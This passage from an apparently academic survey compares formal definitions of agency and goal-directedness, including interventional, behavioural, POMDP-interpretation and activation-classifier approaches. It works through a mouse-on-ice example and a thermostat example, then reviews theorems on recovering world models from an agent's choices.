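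3. Label the variables. V is a decision if its mechanism receives a terminal arrow, and W is a utility if its mechanism sends one. Decisions and utilities that terminal arrows connect belong to the same agent.

For the mouse, the experiments reveal arrows from D to X, from X to U, and from p and q to the decision rule. The arrow from q is terminal because the utility affects no other variable, so there are no downstream effects to cut off. If someone always carried the mouse to a random square, its choice would no longer affect its position, and it would have no reason to respond to q. The arrow from p is not terminal, because the mouse would stop adapting to the ice if it found cheese equally often in either square. The choice is therefore a decision and getting the cheese is a utility, while the position matters only as a means of getting the cheese.

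The test in which the choice has no effect rules out simple reactions, such as those of a toy that rolls towards the smell of cheese. When the cheese is usually on the left, the toy usually rolls left, so its movement responds to q. But its wheels would turn the same way if someone held it in the air, where turning them wouldn't move it. The arrow from q is therefore not terminal, and the toy is not an agent.

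Kenton and colleagues prove that the procedure labels every variable correctly under five assumptions. The most demanding requires any agents in the system to choose optimally after every change to a mechanism. They must also break ties in a fixed order, so they never switch rules for no reason. Without these assumptions, the procedure can still find a decision if the model includes something the system cares about, the available changes alter the best policy, and the system can respond to them, but it may also label something as a decision when it is not one. Another assumption excludes agents with a shared utility. If a robot and a person both act on the person's preferences, the procedure counts them as a single agent.

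Two further theorems concern game graphs, which label decisions and utilities but leave out mechanisms. Under the same assumptions, converting a game graph into a graph with mechanisms and back recovers the original. Starting from a graph with mechanisms, converting to a game graph and back also recovers the original, provided that only decisions have mechanisms that respond to other mechanisms. These linking theorems connect two descriptions of a system under one definition of agency. They do not connect that definition with MEG or with the agents-and-devices definition.

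The condition for converting back can fail in practice. Suppose a system recommends articles and is rewarded for the clicks predicted by a model of the user's original opinions. Earlier researchers concluded from the game graph that such a system would have no incentive to change users' opinions. Kenton and colleagues point out that if the model learned from past users' clicks, a change in how people react to articles would change the predictions and therefore the recommendations. The game graph is the same whether or not this happens, so the arrows between mechanisms are needed to detect it.

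### Why a record of behaviour is not enough

Kenton and colleagues have two objections to the agents-and-devices definition. First, if a system has only a few possible behaviours, mentioning a goal cannot shorten the description of what it does. On the ice, for example, "always go right" is as short as "get the cheese". Second, a system may do the best possible thing by accident, as the rock that blocks a pipe does.

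The rock is a better objection to definitions that consider only success. The agents-and-devices calculation also considers how well a device would predict the behaviour, and a device that does nothing predicts a rock perfectly. But no calculation on recorded behaviour can distinguish two systems with identical records. Suppose a clockwork toy that can only roll right takes the mouse's place on the ice. While q is 0.9, the toy and a mouse that wants cheese both go right every time. The agents-and-devices definition gives them the same probability of being an agent, and MEG gives both the maximum score of 0.69 nats. When q changes to 0.1, the mouse learns to go left, but the toy keeps going right.

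A negative result is harder to interpret, because a mouse that keeps going right after the cheese has moved may have no interest in cheese or may not have noticed the move. Kenton and colleagues therefore require changes that the system can learn about. If a system cannot learn at all, whether it is classified as goal-directed may depend on whether one counts the process that created it as part of the system.

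### The choice of mechanisms

MacDermott and colleagues, two of whom helped write the definition, object that it does not settle what makes a variable a mechanism. In their example, a mouse sees the cheese before moving, and the position of the cheese is an ordinary variable. But this position also determines which move leads to the cheese, so one could label it a mechanism instead. The causal relations would be essentially the same, yet the procedure finds an agent only in the version with mechanisms. MEG avoids the problem because it needs only an ordinary causal model.

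The original definition contains part of an answer. When trials are repeated, a change to a mechanism applies to all of them, so the system can adapt to it. If the cheese moves at random from trial to trial and the mouse sees it each time, its position is an object-level variable. The model then lacks mechanisms only because nobody has added them, so it is incomplete rather than a rival description. Kenton and colleagues also require a clear procedure for measuring and setting every variable, including the mechanisms. This makes the labels less arbitrary, but someone still has to decide what counts as a trial and how long the system has to adapt.

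Kenton and colleagues accept that their results depend on which variables the model includes. Their example has three variables: a designer's blueprint for a thermometer, the thermometer itself, and whether its readings are correct. If the model includes all three, the blueprint is a decision and correctness is a utility. If the model leaves out the blueprint, the thermometer becomes the decision. If it leaves out correctness instead, the blueprint is a decision and the thermometer becomes the utility. The number of agents can also change. Some learning systems combine an "actor", which chooses actions, with a "critic", which estimates how good they are. A detailed model of such a system contains two agents and a coarser model contains one, and Kenton and colleagues regard both models as accurate.

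Defining the Kolmogorov–Sinai entropy also starts with a choice of cells, but the definition removes the dependence on that choice by considering every possible division into cells. Kenton and colleagues give advice on choosing variables, but no comparable rule that would make the result independent of the choice.

### Internal states as beliefs

A definition that uses internal states need not involve changing the environment. Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, consider a machine with a set of internal states. At each step, the machine receives an input and moves to a new state, possibly with some randomness. Each state has a fixed output, which is the machine's action.

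A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a standard model of a decision problem in which the decision-maker cannot see the whole situation. It contains hidden states of the world, a model of how they change and what inputs they produce, and a reward for each action in each hidden state. Interpreting a machine as solving a POMDP also requires an interpretation map, which assigns each of the machine's internal states a belief, meaning a probability distribution over the hidden states.

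The interpretation has to meet two conditions. One is that beliefs change by Bayes' theorem. If the machine is in state m, takes action a, receives input i and moves to state m′, its new belief must be

ψ(h′ | m′) = Σ κ(h′, i | h, a) · ψ(h | m) / Z

where ψ is the interpretation map and the sum runs over the hidden states h. The model κ gives the probability that the world moves from h to h′ and produces the input i after action a. Z makes the new probabilities add up to one. The other condition is that the output in every state is the best action for the belief in that state, taking future rewards into account.

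For example, suppose a machine has two states, A and B. Input 0 always puts it in A, where it goes left, and input 1 always puts it in B, where it goes right. Let 0 be a smell of cheese from the left and 1 a smell from the right. Suppose someone puts the cheese on a random side after each move, and the smell comes from the correct side 80 per cent of the time. We can then interpret A as the belief that the cheese is on the left with probability 0.8, and B as the belief that it is on the right with the same probability.

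Both conditions hold. After a smell from the left, Bayes' theorem gives a probability of (0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8 that the cheese is on the left, whatever the machine believed before. If finding the cheese is worth 1, going left in state A earns 0.8 on average and going right earns 0.2. In state B, these values are reversed. The machine cannot affect where the cheese goes next, so it has nothing further to plan for.

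The conditions do exclude some interpretations. Suppose instead that the cheese stays where it is 90 per cent of the time. A smell from the left should then give a probability of 0.92 that the cheese is on the left if the machine was in A, but only 0.58 if it was in B. The machine ends up in A in both cases, but A can stand for only one belief, so this interpretation fails.

None of this depends on the machine's real surroundings, which need not contain any cheese. Biehl and Virgo require beliefs to be consistent but not necessarily correct. They also do not consider how the machine came about. The machine never observes the rewards that the interpretation assigns to it.

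The definition depends on the machine's internal states as well as its behaviour. Suppose the machine goes left in both states, and cheese is worth 10 on the left and 1 on the right. Even in B, going left earns 0.2 × 10 = 2 on average, compared with 0.8 for going right, so the machine can still have beliefs that change with the smell. A machine with only one state that always goes left behaves the same way, but its single state can stand for only one belief.

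### One machine, many interpretations

The interpretation map comes from Virgo, Biehl and McGregor (2021), who studied beliefs without goals or actions in *Interpreting Dynamical Systems as Bayesian Reasoners*. They point out that a machine may have several interpretations that are not equivalent. In one of their examples, a machine counts how often it has received each of two inputs. It can be interpreted as estimating the unknown bias of a coin, or as working out which of two particular biases the coin has.

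The two-state machine that follows the smell also has many interpretations. The smell could be correct with any probability above 0.5, as long as the beliefs change to match. The inputs could instead be signs of a cat, with 0 meaning that the cat is probably on the right, and the machine would be avoiding the cat. Another interpretation keeps the beliefs but gives every outcome the same reward. Every action is then optimal, so the machine satisfies the definition if any choice between equally good actions is allowed. This is the problem of trivial utility functions again. MEG gives such a utility function a score of zero, but Biehl and Virgo's definition doesn't assign scores.

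According to Virgo and colleagues, one can test whether an interpretation of a machine is consistent by measuring how the machine changes state, but the machine's dynamics cannot determine which consistent interpretation is correct. They leave open whether other evidence, such as a designer's intention or an evolutionary history, could do so. Biehl and Virgo therefore use "agent" to mean a machine together with an interpretation. Whether such a pair meets their definition is objective, but an observer has to supply the interpretation.

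Requiring exact Bayesian updating also makes the definition fragile. Virgo and colleagues show that if a machine with finitely many states can move from any state to any other after any input, it has only trivial interpretations, in which every state stands for the same belief. Suppose the two-state machine enters the wrong state 1 per cent of the time. Its states A and B must then stand for the same belief. But the definition assigns one best action to each belief, and the machine goes left in A and right in B, so it no longer has any interpretation as an agent. If the causal model includes the smell, MEG falls only from 0.69 to 0.64 nats. Biehl and Virgo acknowledge that their definition does not cover approximate reasoning, which is probably the only kind animals do.

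### A classifier on network activations

Xu and Rivera use a statistical method that tolerates errors and can be applied to large neural networks. Their score is a ratio, which they estimate by generating equal numbers of examples from a more and a less goal-directed source and training a classifier to tell them apart. If the classifier gives a probability P that an example came from the more goal-directed source, the score is P/(1 − P). A probability of 0.7 gives a score of about 2.3.

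One version compares policies for sparse reward functions, which reward only a few events, with policies for functions that reward many. Xu and Rivera expect sparse rewards to favour policies that look far ahead. Sparse reward functions are also simple to specify, which helps rule out contrived goals.

They first tried the classifier on random environments with ten states and four actions, using features of the policy as input. The most informative feature was whether the policy ever chose to stay in the same state. Policies with higher scores stayed in the same state less often and kept more of the other states within reach, which earlier work associates with seeking power.

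For language models, Xu and Rivera changed the classifier's input to activations, the numbers a network computes internally as it processes text. They trained two copies of Meta's LLaMA-2-7B on school mathematics problems. One copy learned from its errors on every token (a word or part of a word) of each text, and the other from its error on a single random token, which they treated as an analogue of a sparse reward. They gave the classifier both copies' activations, then tested it on models trained on a different set of problems. It rated models trained on one token per text as the most likely to have had sparse training, followed by those trained on ten tokens and then those trained on all tokens.

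Xu and Rivera describe their definition as agnostic about a system's internal structure, and the ratio itself takes a policy as input. Their measurement on language models takes activations instead, so P/(1 − P) estimates how much more likely those activations are after sparse training than after dense training. Two networks with the same policy could therefore get different scores.

It is also doubtful that this score measures goal-directedness. If the single token is chosen at random, the average error over many choices is the same as the error over the whole text. Both copies then learn to make the same predictions, but from different amounts of feedback. The code Xu and Rivera describe uses the last tokens instead, which would concentrate the training on the end of each text. In either case, the classifier detects traces of a training method, and inferring a goal from those traces requires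 a further argument.

Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that any classifier of this kind could work. Systems may pursue the same goal through very different internal processes, which philosophers call multiple realizability, so a classifier trained on some systems may fail on others. Xu and Rivera varied the problems and the number of tokens but kept to one family of models, so their results do not answer this objection. Rajcic and Søgaard also argue that a goal may lie partly outside the system. A mouse may be searching for cheese even if it is aware only of looking for something yellow. Biehl and Virgo's definition can treat the mouse as searching for cheese, since the goal is part of the interpretation, but it may equally allow an interpretation in which the mouse wants anything yellow.

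To support their case, Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two artificial classification tasks. They then trained a classifier to predict from a network's weights which task the network had learned. The classifier did no better than chance. They conclude that networks do not encode goals directly, although they concede that the result may be due to the type of classifier they used.

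This is weak evidence against Xu and Rivera's method, because the classifier had a different input and a different task. Weights are the fixed numbers that training produces, while activations also depend on the text the network is processing. Reordering a network's hidden units changes the list of weights but not what the network computes. A classifier may therefore fail on weights even if the activations contain the information it needs.

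### What each definition requires

The table compares the behavioural, interventional and internal definitions. Adjusting numbers within a row, such as the prior weights in the agents-and-devices definition, does not supply the result of an intervention or a rule for changing internal states. The definitions also differ in their outputs. A theorem linking MEG with Biehl and Virgo's definition, for example, would have to relate a score for a policy to a yes-or-no answer about a machine and its interpretation.

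| Definition | Input object | Output | Choices the observer has to make |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents and devices (Orseau and colleagues) | A history of observations and actions | Probability | Environment model, classes of goals and devices with their weights, model of mistakes, prior probability of an agent |
| MEG (MacDermott and colleagues) | A policy and a causal model | Score | Decision variables, and a utility function or target variables |
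| Policy ratio (Xu and Rivera) | A complete policy in a known environment | Score | Two ways of generating policies, including how to draw reward functions and how close to optimal the policies must be |
| Use of abilities (Everitt and colleagues) | Average return on a task and an estimate of the system's abilities | Score | Task and its measure of return, tests of ability, method of predicting the best possible return |
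| Adaptive policy (Kenton and colleagues) | Results of interventions on object-level and mechanism variables | Yes or no for each variable | Variables, which of them are mechanisms, time allowed for learning, whether to include the process that created the system |
| POMDP interpretation (Biehl and Virgo) | A machine's internal states, its rule for changing them and its outputs | Yes or no for each interpretation | Hidden states, model of the world, interpretation map, rewards and how much future rewards count |
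| Activation classifier (Xu and Rivera) | Activations of a trained network | Probability, which one can convert to a score | Training methods that stand for more and less goal-directed systems, example networks and texts, type of classifier |

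## One thermostat judged by three definitions

A thermostat is simple enough to judge by hand under MEG, the agents-and-devices definition, and Kenton and colleagues' adaptive-policy definition. It is also an old test case, and Orseau and colleagues report that Dennett called it the simplest artefact that can sustain the intentional stance.

Suppose a room starts each step either cold (two degrees below a target temperature) or warm (two degrees above it), with equal probability and regardless of earlier steps. The thermostat turns the heater on exactly when the room is cold. The heater raises the temperature by two degrees when on and has no effect when off. The comfort utility is minus the number of degrees between the target and the temperature at the end of the step.

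### The score for the policy

In a cold room, turning the heater on gives a utility of 0 and leaving it off gives −2. In a warm room, turning it on gives −4 and leaving it off gives −2. The thermostat takes the better action in both rooms, and no other policy does as well. MEG therefore has the highest value possible for a choice between two actions, log 2 (0.69 nats).

A thermostat stuck in the "on" position has an average utility of −2, the same as random switching, so its MEG for comfort is zero. If the utility is instead the temperature itself, the stuck thermostat is the only optimal policy and scores 0.69. In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) use a similar case, a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees and that one can describe as having that goal. They infer that whether a system meaningfully pursues a goal depends on a reference point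 that somebody has to choose. For MEG, the reference point is the utility function, which determines the stuck thermostat's score once an observer has fixed it.

### The probability from ten steps

For the agents-and-devices definition, suppose an observer has recorded ten steps, five in a cold room and five in a warm one. The class of goals contains comfort and discomfort, with equal weights. All ten actions were the best ones for comfort, so their probability under that goal is 1/11 when averaged over all error rates as before. None was best for discomfort, but the average includes agents that err at every step, so the actions also have probability 1/11 under that goal. Their probability under the agent mixture is therefore 1/11.

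Let each device have one probability of turning the heater on in a cold room and another in a warm room, with all pairs of probabilities equally weighted. Five identical actions in the same situation then have an average probability of 1/6, and the two situations together give 1/36. With equal priors,

P(agent | history) = (1/11) / (1/11 + 1/36) = 36/47 ≈ 0.77

The table shows how the result moves when the record or one of the classes changes.

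| Change to the example | Agent mixture | Device mixture | Probability of an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1/11 | 1/36 | 0.77 |
| Only two steps, one cold and one warm | 1/3 | 1/4 | 0.57 |
| 100 steps, fifty cold and fifty warm | 1/101 | 1/2,601 | 0.96 |
| Two more goals, the hottest and the coolest possible room | 23/504 | 1/36 | 0.62 |
| The same four goals, but only four devices, each with one fixed rule and an unknown error rate | 23/504 | 23/504 | 0.50 |

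A longer record favours the agent because an agent with a given goal has only one unknown number, its error rate, while a device in this class has two unknown probabilities. The odds in favour of the agent grow to about a quarter of the number of steps. Adding goals favours the device, since the extra goals take prior weight away from comfort and predict the switching badly. If all the extra goals predict as badly as these two, a class of seven goals is enough to make a device the more probable explanation of the ten steps.

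These numbers seem to conflict with the view of Orseau and colleagues, who place the thermostat "on the knife edge" between agent and device because "heat when the temperature is below the setting" and "keep the temperature close to the setting" are about equally simple descriptions. The last row of the table matches their view. It uses four devices: one always turns the heater on, one never does, one does so only in the cold, and one does so only in the warm. Each rule is the best way to pursue one of the four goals, so the two mixtures are equal for any record, and the probability stays at 0.5 however long the observer watches. The thermostat is a borderline case if the observer gives the rule and the goal equal weight, and a fairly clear agent if the observer starts with a vaguer idea of what devices do.

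Attributing a goal can also be justified when it unites many different reactions. The philosopher Jonathan Bennett imposes a "unity condition" of this kind in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*. An animal seeks food in many ways, in response to many kinds of sensory input, and a physiological description is unlikely to reveal what these have in common. A thermostat reacts in one way to one kind of reading, so attributing a goal to it unites very little. The calculation gives a similar result. If a climate control system meets ten different situations once each and always chooses whichever of two actions comfort requires, the agent mixture is still 1/11. But a device now needs a separate probability for each situation, so the device mixture falls to 1/1,024. The probability of an agent rises to 0.99, although the record is the same length as before.

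### A heater that cools

Now suppose someone rewires the heater so that it lowers the temperature by two degrees. Kenton and colleagues use this change to test a thermostat. In a cold room, turning the heater on now gives −4 and leaving it off gives −2. In a warm room, the values are 0 and −2. The thermostat still turns the heater on in a cold room and leaves it off in a warm one, so it takes the worse action every time.

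MEG stays at 0.69 nats because the thermostat has gone from the single best policy to the single worst. The signed version that MacDermott and colleagues mention would change from 0.69 to −0.69.

The agents-and-devices probability also stays at 0.77 for the same ten readings and actions, since comfort and discomfort swap roles. An observer could make the calculation sensitive to the rewiring by allowing comfort as the only goal and excluding agents that err more than half the time. The probability of an agent would then be 0.87 with the ordinary heater and 0.003 with the rewired one. In a real room, where the temperature carries over from one step to the next, the record would also change. Once the room was cold, the thermostat would keep cooling it, and the observer would see ten cold readings with the heater on each time. Under the original assumptions, both mixtures would be 1/11 and the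 probability would be exactly 0.5.

Under Kenton and colleagues' definition, whether the thermostat is an agent depends on whether its rule would change in response to the rewiring. An installed thermostat keeps its rule, so it is not an agent. But if the designers had known that the heater would cool the room, they would probably have built a thermostat that turns it on when the room is too warm. The thermostat together with the process that created it therefore adapts and counts as an agent.

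*When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) agrees about the installed thermostat. It gives the thermostat partial credit for feedback, since the device senses the effect of its own switching, but classifies it as a "delegated system" rather than an agent because it cannot revise anything. *A Matter of Time* (2026) also considers more than present behaviour. A flame, a hurricane, a thermostat and a cell can all be stable, but the norms that govern their persistence have different origins. If any preferred state that an observer can identify is enough for agency, the concept no longer distinguishes between them.

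The verdict on the thermostat with its designers is more contentious. In an online discussion of the paper by Kenton and colleagues, a reader objected that most people think of agents as physical systems and would find it strange to call a system plus its creation process an agent. A co-author replied to another reader that the thermostat inherits its agency from the people who designed it. By the same reasoning, whatever agency a spinal reflex has comes from evolution, since humans would have evolved other reflexes in another environment. The co-author contrasted such cases with "proper agents" such as humans, which can adapt without anyone redesigning them, though an ant probably doesn't quite qualify.

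An object can easily inherit agency. A rock that happens to fit a pipe is not an agent, but if a plumber chose it for its size, the rock and the plumber's choice together are an agent, because the plumber would have picked a larger rock for a wider pipe. This is a reason to report the verdict on the rock alone separately from the verdict on the rock and the choice together, since summarizing the second as "the rock is an agent" would be misleading.

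Allowing more time for adaptation doesn't remove the difference between the two verdicts, because an installed thermostat never adapts, however long we wait. Somebody has to replace it, and then the household or the manufacturer has adapted. In *Agency from a causal perspective*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues do suggest measuring adaptation at several timescales, from a person putting on a coat against the cold to a species evolving thicker fur. For a mouse that learns slowly, the waiting time is a parameter, because the same mouse is there at the end.

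### A trained policy with frozen weights

Reinforcement learning trains a system by rewarding it for good results. Developers often stop training before deploying the system, which freezes its weights. Kenton and colleagues treat this case like the thermostat. Most such systems would pursue something different only if someone retrained them in a different environment, so they count the training process as an agent, but generally not the frozen system. In their view, simple agents often owe much of their goal-directedness to the process that creates them.

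AlphaGo's policy network can play go at a high level without searching through future moves, so it too merely reacts to its input, the position on the board. Even so, Orseau and colleagues find it the easier system to describe as an agent. The network resembles the climate control system above but handles vastly more situations. But if the rules changed so that the player with less territory won, the network, with its weights frozen and only the board as input, would keep choosing moves that suit the old rules.

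A system with frozen weights can sometimes still adapt, which is why the word "generally" matters. For example, a thermostat could have a fixed program that records whether the heater last raised or lowered the temperature, then chooses the action that should bring the room closer to the target. After using the rewired heater once, this thermostat would start turning it on in warm rooms. It would pass the test that the ordinary thermostat fails, without any change to its program. As long as the heater works normally, the two thermostats behave identically and get the same MEG and agents-and-devices probability.

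Some AI systems work like this second thermostat. *Zeva* (2026) describes a robot controller whose weights stay fixed while it is in use. It records what the robot saw and did and how the scene changed, and uses this record when choosing the next action. Language models can similarly adapt to earlier attempts and rewards included in the prompt. *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity* (2026), a survey of such methods, concludes that a model with fixed weights can still carry out something like a learning rule as it processes the text. It also warns that a large change in the model's actions is not enough to show this, since the new actions must also do better at the task the context implies.

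For these systems, "the policy" can mean either the rule that takes the whole record to an action, which never changes, or the rule that takes the present situation to an action, which changes as the record grows. *Imitation Dominates Reinforcement* (2026) calls the second rule the induced policy. Abel and colleagues point out more generally that a policy can count as adaptive because its output changes, or as fixed because it always gives the same output for the same input. An ordinary thermostat adapts to the temperature in the first sense. Kenton and colleagues' more specific definition requires a system to adapt to a change in what its actions bring about, and this condition separates the two thermostats.

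### Which verdicts conflict

Kenton and colleagues deny that a thermostat is an agent but accept that the thermostat with its designers is one. These judgments are consistent because they are about two different things. The same is true of judgments about the frozen policy and the training process. Similarly, the complexity of a message can far exceed the entropy of its source without the two measures conflicting.

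MEG and the adaptive-policy definition both apply to the installed thermostat, but they concern different facts about it. MEG's score of 0.69 measures how well comfort predicts the switching with the present heater, while "not an agent" means that the switching would stay the same with another heater. Both can be true, and neither implies the other. The ten-step record, by contrast, is evidence about the policy, and the probability inferred from it can rise from 0.77 to 0.96 without any change in the thermostat.

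AlphaGo's policy network is a better candidate for a real disagreement, because both sides mean the network alone, without the training that produced it, and Kenton and colleagues present their definition as an improvement on the earlier one. But both sides can still agree on everything the network does or would do, including that it plays to win under the present rules and would not adjust to new ones. Their remaining dispute is over which of these facts should decide whether to call the network an agent.

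The dispute over whether the thermostat is a borderline case has a different source. The same record and the same use of Bayes' rule can give a probability of 0.77 or 0.5, depending on the classes of goals and devices used. Likewise, the signed and unsigned versions of MEG use the same policy, causal model and utility function, and differ only in how they treat results worse than chance. The MEG case is the closest to one in which two Rényi entropies rank the same two distributions differently by uncertainty. The inputs are identical, and anyone can convert one answer into the other by checking whether the thermostat does better or worse than random switching.

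Abel and colleagues conclude from such examples that agency is relative to a frame, which includes a boundary around the system, and they call the choice of frame arbitrary. They acknowledge that the boundary may be a special case, because it determines which system is in question. Practical purposes can often guide where to draw it. A developer who wants to know how a frozen model will cope when its surroundings change needs the verdict on the model alone. If the company keeps retraining the model after release, the developer also needs the verdict on the training process, which may adapt to changes that the frozen model would ignore.

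## Results that connect behaviour to internal structure

Inferring a system's internal structure from its policy, or its goal from its behaviour, requires a theorem. The most developed theorems of this kind concern world models, which are sets of predictions about how the environment responds to actions. Under some conditions, an observer can work out a world model from a system's choices alone.

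### Recovering a world model from choices

In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) consider an environment with a finite number of states and at least two actions. Each action leads to the next state with fixed probabilities that depend only on the current state and the action. The agent always sees the current state and can get from any state to any other.

The agent takes goals as instructions. A simple goal is to reach a certain state or take a certain action now, at the next step or eventually. A goal can also be a sequence of simple goals, and its depth is the number of simple goals in the sequence. A goal may also include alternatives, such as repairing a machine or finding an engineer to report it to. The policy takes the instruction and the history and returns an action, without randomness.

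Richens and colleagues assume only that the agent is competent, not that it is rational. For every goal up to some depth n, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best chance any policy could have. They call δ the failure rate. If δ is 0.2 and the best policy achieves a goal half the time, the agent must achieve it at least 40 per cent of the time.

To illustrate their procedure with the mouse on ice, suppose that the mouse follows instructions and can return to the middle after each try. An observer wants to know p, the probability that the mouse reaches the right-hand square when it tries to go right. The observer tells it to try ten times and lets it succeed in either of two ways, by reaching that square at most r times or by reaching it more than r times. Each alternative starts with a different move, so the mouse has to commit at once and the observer can see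 which it picked.

If p is 0.75, the mouse has a 53 per cent chance of reaching the square more than 7 times, but only a 24 per cent chance of more than 8. An optimal mouse therefore picks "more than r" for every r up to 7 and "at most r" from 8 upwards. The observer doesn't know p, but can calculate that an optimal mouse would switch at 8 only if p were between about 0.74 and 0.84. With 100 tries, the mouse switches at 75, which narrows the range to between 0.744 and 0.754. Repeating the procedure for every state, action and outcome gives a complete set of transition probabilities.

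A mouse with a positive failure rate may switch at the wrong point. If δ is 0.1, it could switch at 7, where its chances under the two alternatives are almost equal. The theorem limits the resulting error in the estimate P̂ of a transition probability P:

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

Each try adds two steps to the goal and the opening move adds one, so ten tries make a goal of depth 21. The table gives the bound for P = 0.75.

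| Depth | δ = 0 | δ = 0.5 | δ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 | 0.14 | 0.19 | 0.43 |
| 201 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.14 |
| 2,001 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.04 |

For any failure rate below 1, the bound approaches zero as the depth grows. An agent that keeps up even a tenth of the best possible success rate at great depth must therefore have accurate information about its environment. Rare events are an exception. For a transition with probability 0.001, the bound at depth 201 is 0.003 even for an optimal agent, so the agent need not know that the transition can happen.

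Richens and colleagues prove that if an agent cares only about the next step, its policy puts no limits on any transition probability, even if the agent is optimal at every immediate goal. For example, a mouse that wants to be in the right-hand square one step from now has to know which move makes this most likely, but not how likely it is.

They also tested the procedure on agents trained in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Agents with more training data succeeded at deeper goals, and the average error of the recovered model fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's condition, but in this small environment a low average failure rate was enough to recover the model. The proof requires competence at only n suitable goals rather than every goal up to depth n.

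### Competence, scores and stored models

The theorem links competence at many goals to a world model that an observer can recover, but it does not equate two scores of goal-directedness. A mouse on the ice that wants only cheese always goes right, and MEG gives it the maximum score of 0.69 nats. But going right is best whenever p and the probability that the cheese is on the right are both above one half, or both below it. An observer can learn nothing else about either number from the policy, so a high MEG does not guarantee a recoverable world model. A program that predicts the ice perfectly but never acts has a world model but no goal.

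An observer can sometimes recover a model from an agent that has no separate component for it. For example, a table could list the instructions about the ice and give the correct first move for each. An observer could work out p from the table, although p appears nowhere in it and the table makes no predictions. Richens and colleagues accept that their proof shows that the policy encodes a world model, not that the agent uses one to plan. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, notes that the term "world model" is loosely defined and that even a policy can count as implicitly containing one.

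Unlike Richens and colleagues' result, Biehl and Virgo's internal definition requires a system's internal states to change as beliefs should. But it allows those beliefs to be false, whereas the recovered probabilities must be close to the real ones. Richens and colleagues also describe a variant in which the agent does well according to its own model. The same procedure then recovers that model, whether or not it is accurate. Because this variant assumes that the agent has a model, it cannot be used to prove that the agent has one.

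*What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) gets closer to a result about internal states. Its agents receive no label for the task or environment and observe only their own history, so whatever they learn about the environment must be in their memory. The question is therefore what a successful agent's memory must encode, rather than what an observer can learn by giving the agent different instructions.

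Such results can prove less than they appear to. In 1970 Roger Conant and Ross Ashby argued that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. Richens and colleagues object that the proof shows only that, under strong assumptions, an agent that minimises the entropy of its environment has a deterministic policy. Such a policy might take the same action in every state. A mouse that always turns right, for example, has a deterministic policy without being a model of its surroundings.

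### Random choices, hidden states and uneven skill

Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extends the theorem to agents that choose partly at random. The observer looks for the value of r at which the mouse becomes more likely to pick "at most r" than "more than r". With k tries, the error is at most

√( 2P(1 − P)L / k ) + 2L / (3k) + 1/k, where L = ln( 2(1 − δ) / (1 − 2δ) )

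For P = 0.75, 100 tries and a failure rate of 0.2, this gives 0.077, compared with 0.048 from the original bound for a deterministic agent.

The extension requires a failure rate below one half because a mouse can achieve a rate of one half on these goals without knowing anything about the ice. If it tosses a coin to choose between "at most r" and "more than r", it fails exactly half the time whatever p is, since exactly one of the two must happen.

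Cifuentes proves the same bound for agents that cannot see which state they are in, and admits this is counterintuitive. The result holds because the goals have no time limit. A mouse in the dark can wander at random until it happens to have made the required number of tries, so only its first move depends on knowing p. The goals also refer to the mouse's true position, so it can succeed without ever finding out. If they referred to what the mouse observes, and every square looked the same, an optimal mouse would not need to know p. The result might also fail if the goals had a time limit.

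For deterministic agents, Cifuentes found a simpler set of instructions, in which the agent chooses to attempt either a run of successes or a run of failures. An optimal mouse would rather try to reach the right-hand square four times in a row (probability 0.32) than try to slip once in a single attempt (0.25), but it would rather try to slip once than to reach the square five times in a row (0.24). These two choices alone imply that p is between 0.724 and 0.755. With longer runs, the error falls in proportion to (log n)/n, which is faster than 1/√n.

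Real agents are better at some things than others, which limits any theorem that assumes the same failure rate for every goal. *World Models in Pieces* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proves that if a deterministic policy depends only on the goal and the present state and is not optimal, then for any failure rate below 1 there is a goal on which the policy exceeds that rate. Small shortfalls can multiply, so an agent that achieves 99 per cent of the best possible performance at each of 100 stages achieves only 37 per cent overall.

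Lu and colleagues therefore certify one transition at a time. For a certified transition, the error is at most

1 / (2(n + 1)(1 − 2δ)) + δP(1 − P) / (1 − 2δ)

The part that depends on the depth n shrinks faster than the bound of Richens and colleagues, but the other part does not shrink with depth. For P = 0.75, n = 100 and δ = 0.1, the total is 0.03. Their algorithm issues a certificate by comparing the agent's choices with the true probability, which the observer must already know. The observer can therefore use it to confirm that an agent has a known probability right, but not to learn an unknown probability from the agent.

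### Adapting to changed environments

The earlier paper *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves a result closer to the interventional definition. The agent has one known utility function and faces many changes to its environment. If it responds to each change with an optimal policy, an observer can recover the causal model of everything that influences the utility.

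Suppose the mouse stands on firm ground, where it always reaches the square it chooses, and the cheese is on the right with unknown probability q. Before each trial, an experimenter moves the cheese to the left with probability m, and lets the mouse learn this. The chance that the cheese is on the right is now q(1 − m). If the mouse goes right when m is just below 4/9 and left when it is just above, then q(1 − 4/9) must be 1/2, so q is 0.9. With other mixtures of changes, the experimenter can work out how several variables influence each other, including the direction of the arrows between them.

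The theorem requires that the observer know the utility function, that the experimenter be able to change every relevant variable, and that the best policy depend on the environment. It also requires that the agent's choice not affect the variables that determine its utility. This last condition excludes most tasks with several steps, as well as the icy floor, where the mouse's choice affects its position, which in turn affects whether it gets the cheese. There are also rare exceptions, such as a variable that affects how much the utility fluctuates but not its average.

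If the agent's expected utility is always within a small amount of the best possible, the causal model can still be recovered, with an error that grows in proportion to that amount. Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that an approximately correct causal model is enough to find good policies after such changes. In this setting, adapting well is therefore equivalent to having the information in a causal model.

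The theorem requires more adaptation than the definition by Kenton and colleagues does. A mouse that switches sides when q changes from 0.9 to 0.1 meets their definition, but an observer who sees only that switch cannot reconstruct a causal model. Richens and colleagues point out that adapting to new environments requires strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals in the same environment. Transition probabilities do not always determine which of two simultaneous variables causes the other, and an agent that faces only new goals does not need to know.

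### Separating goals from mistakes

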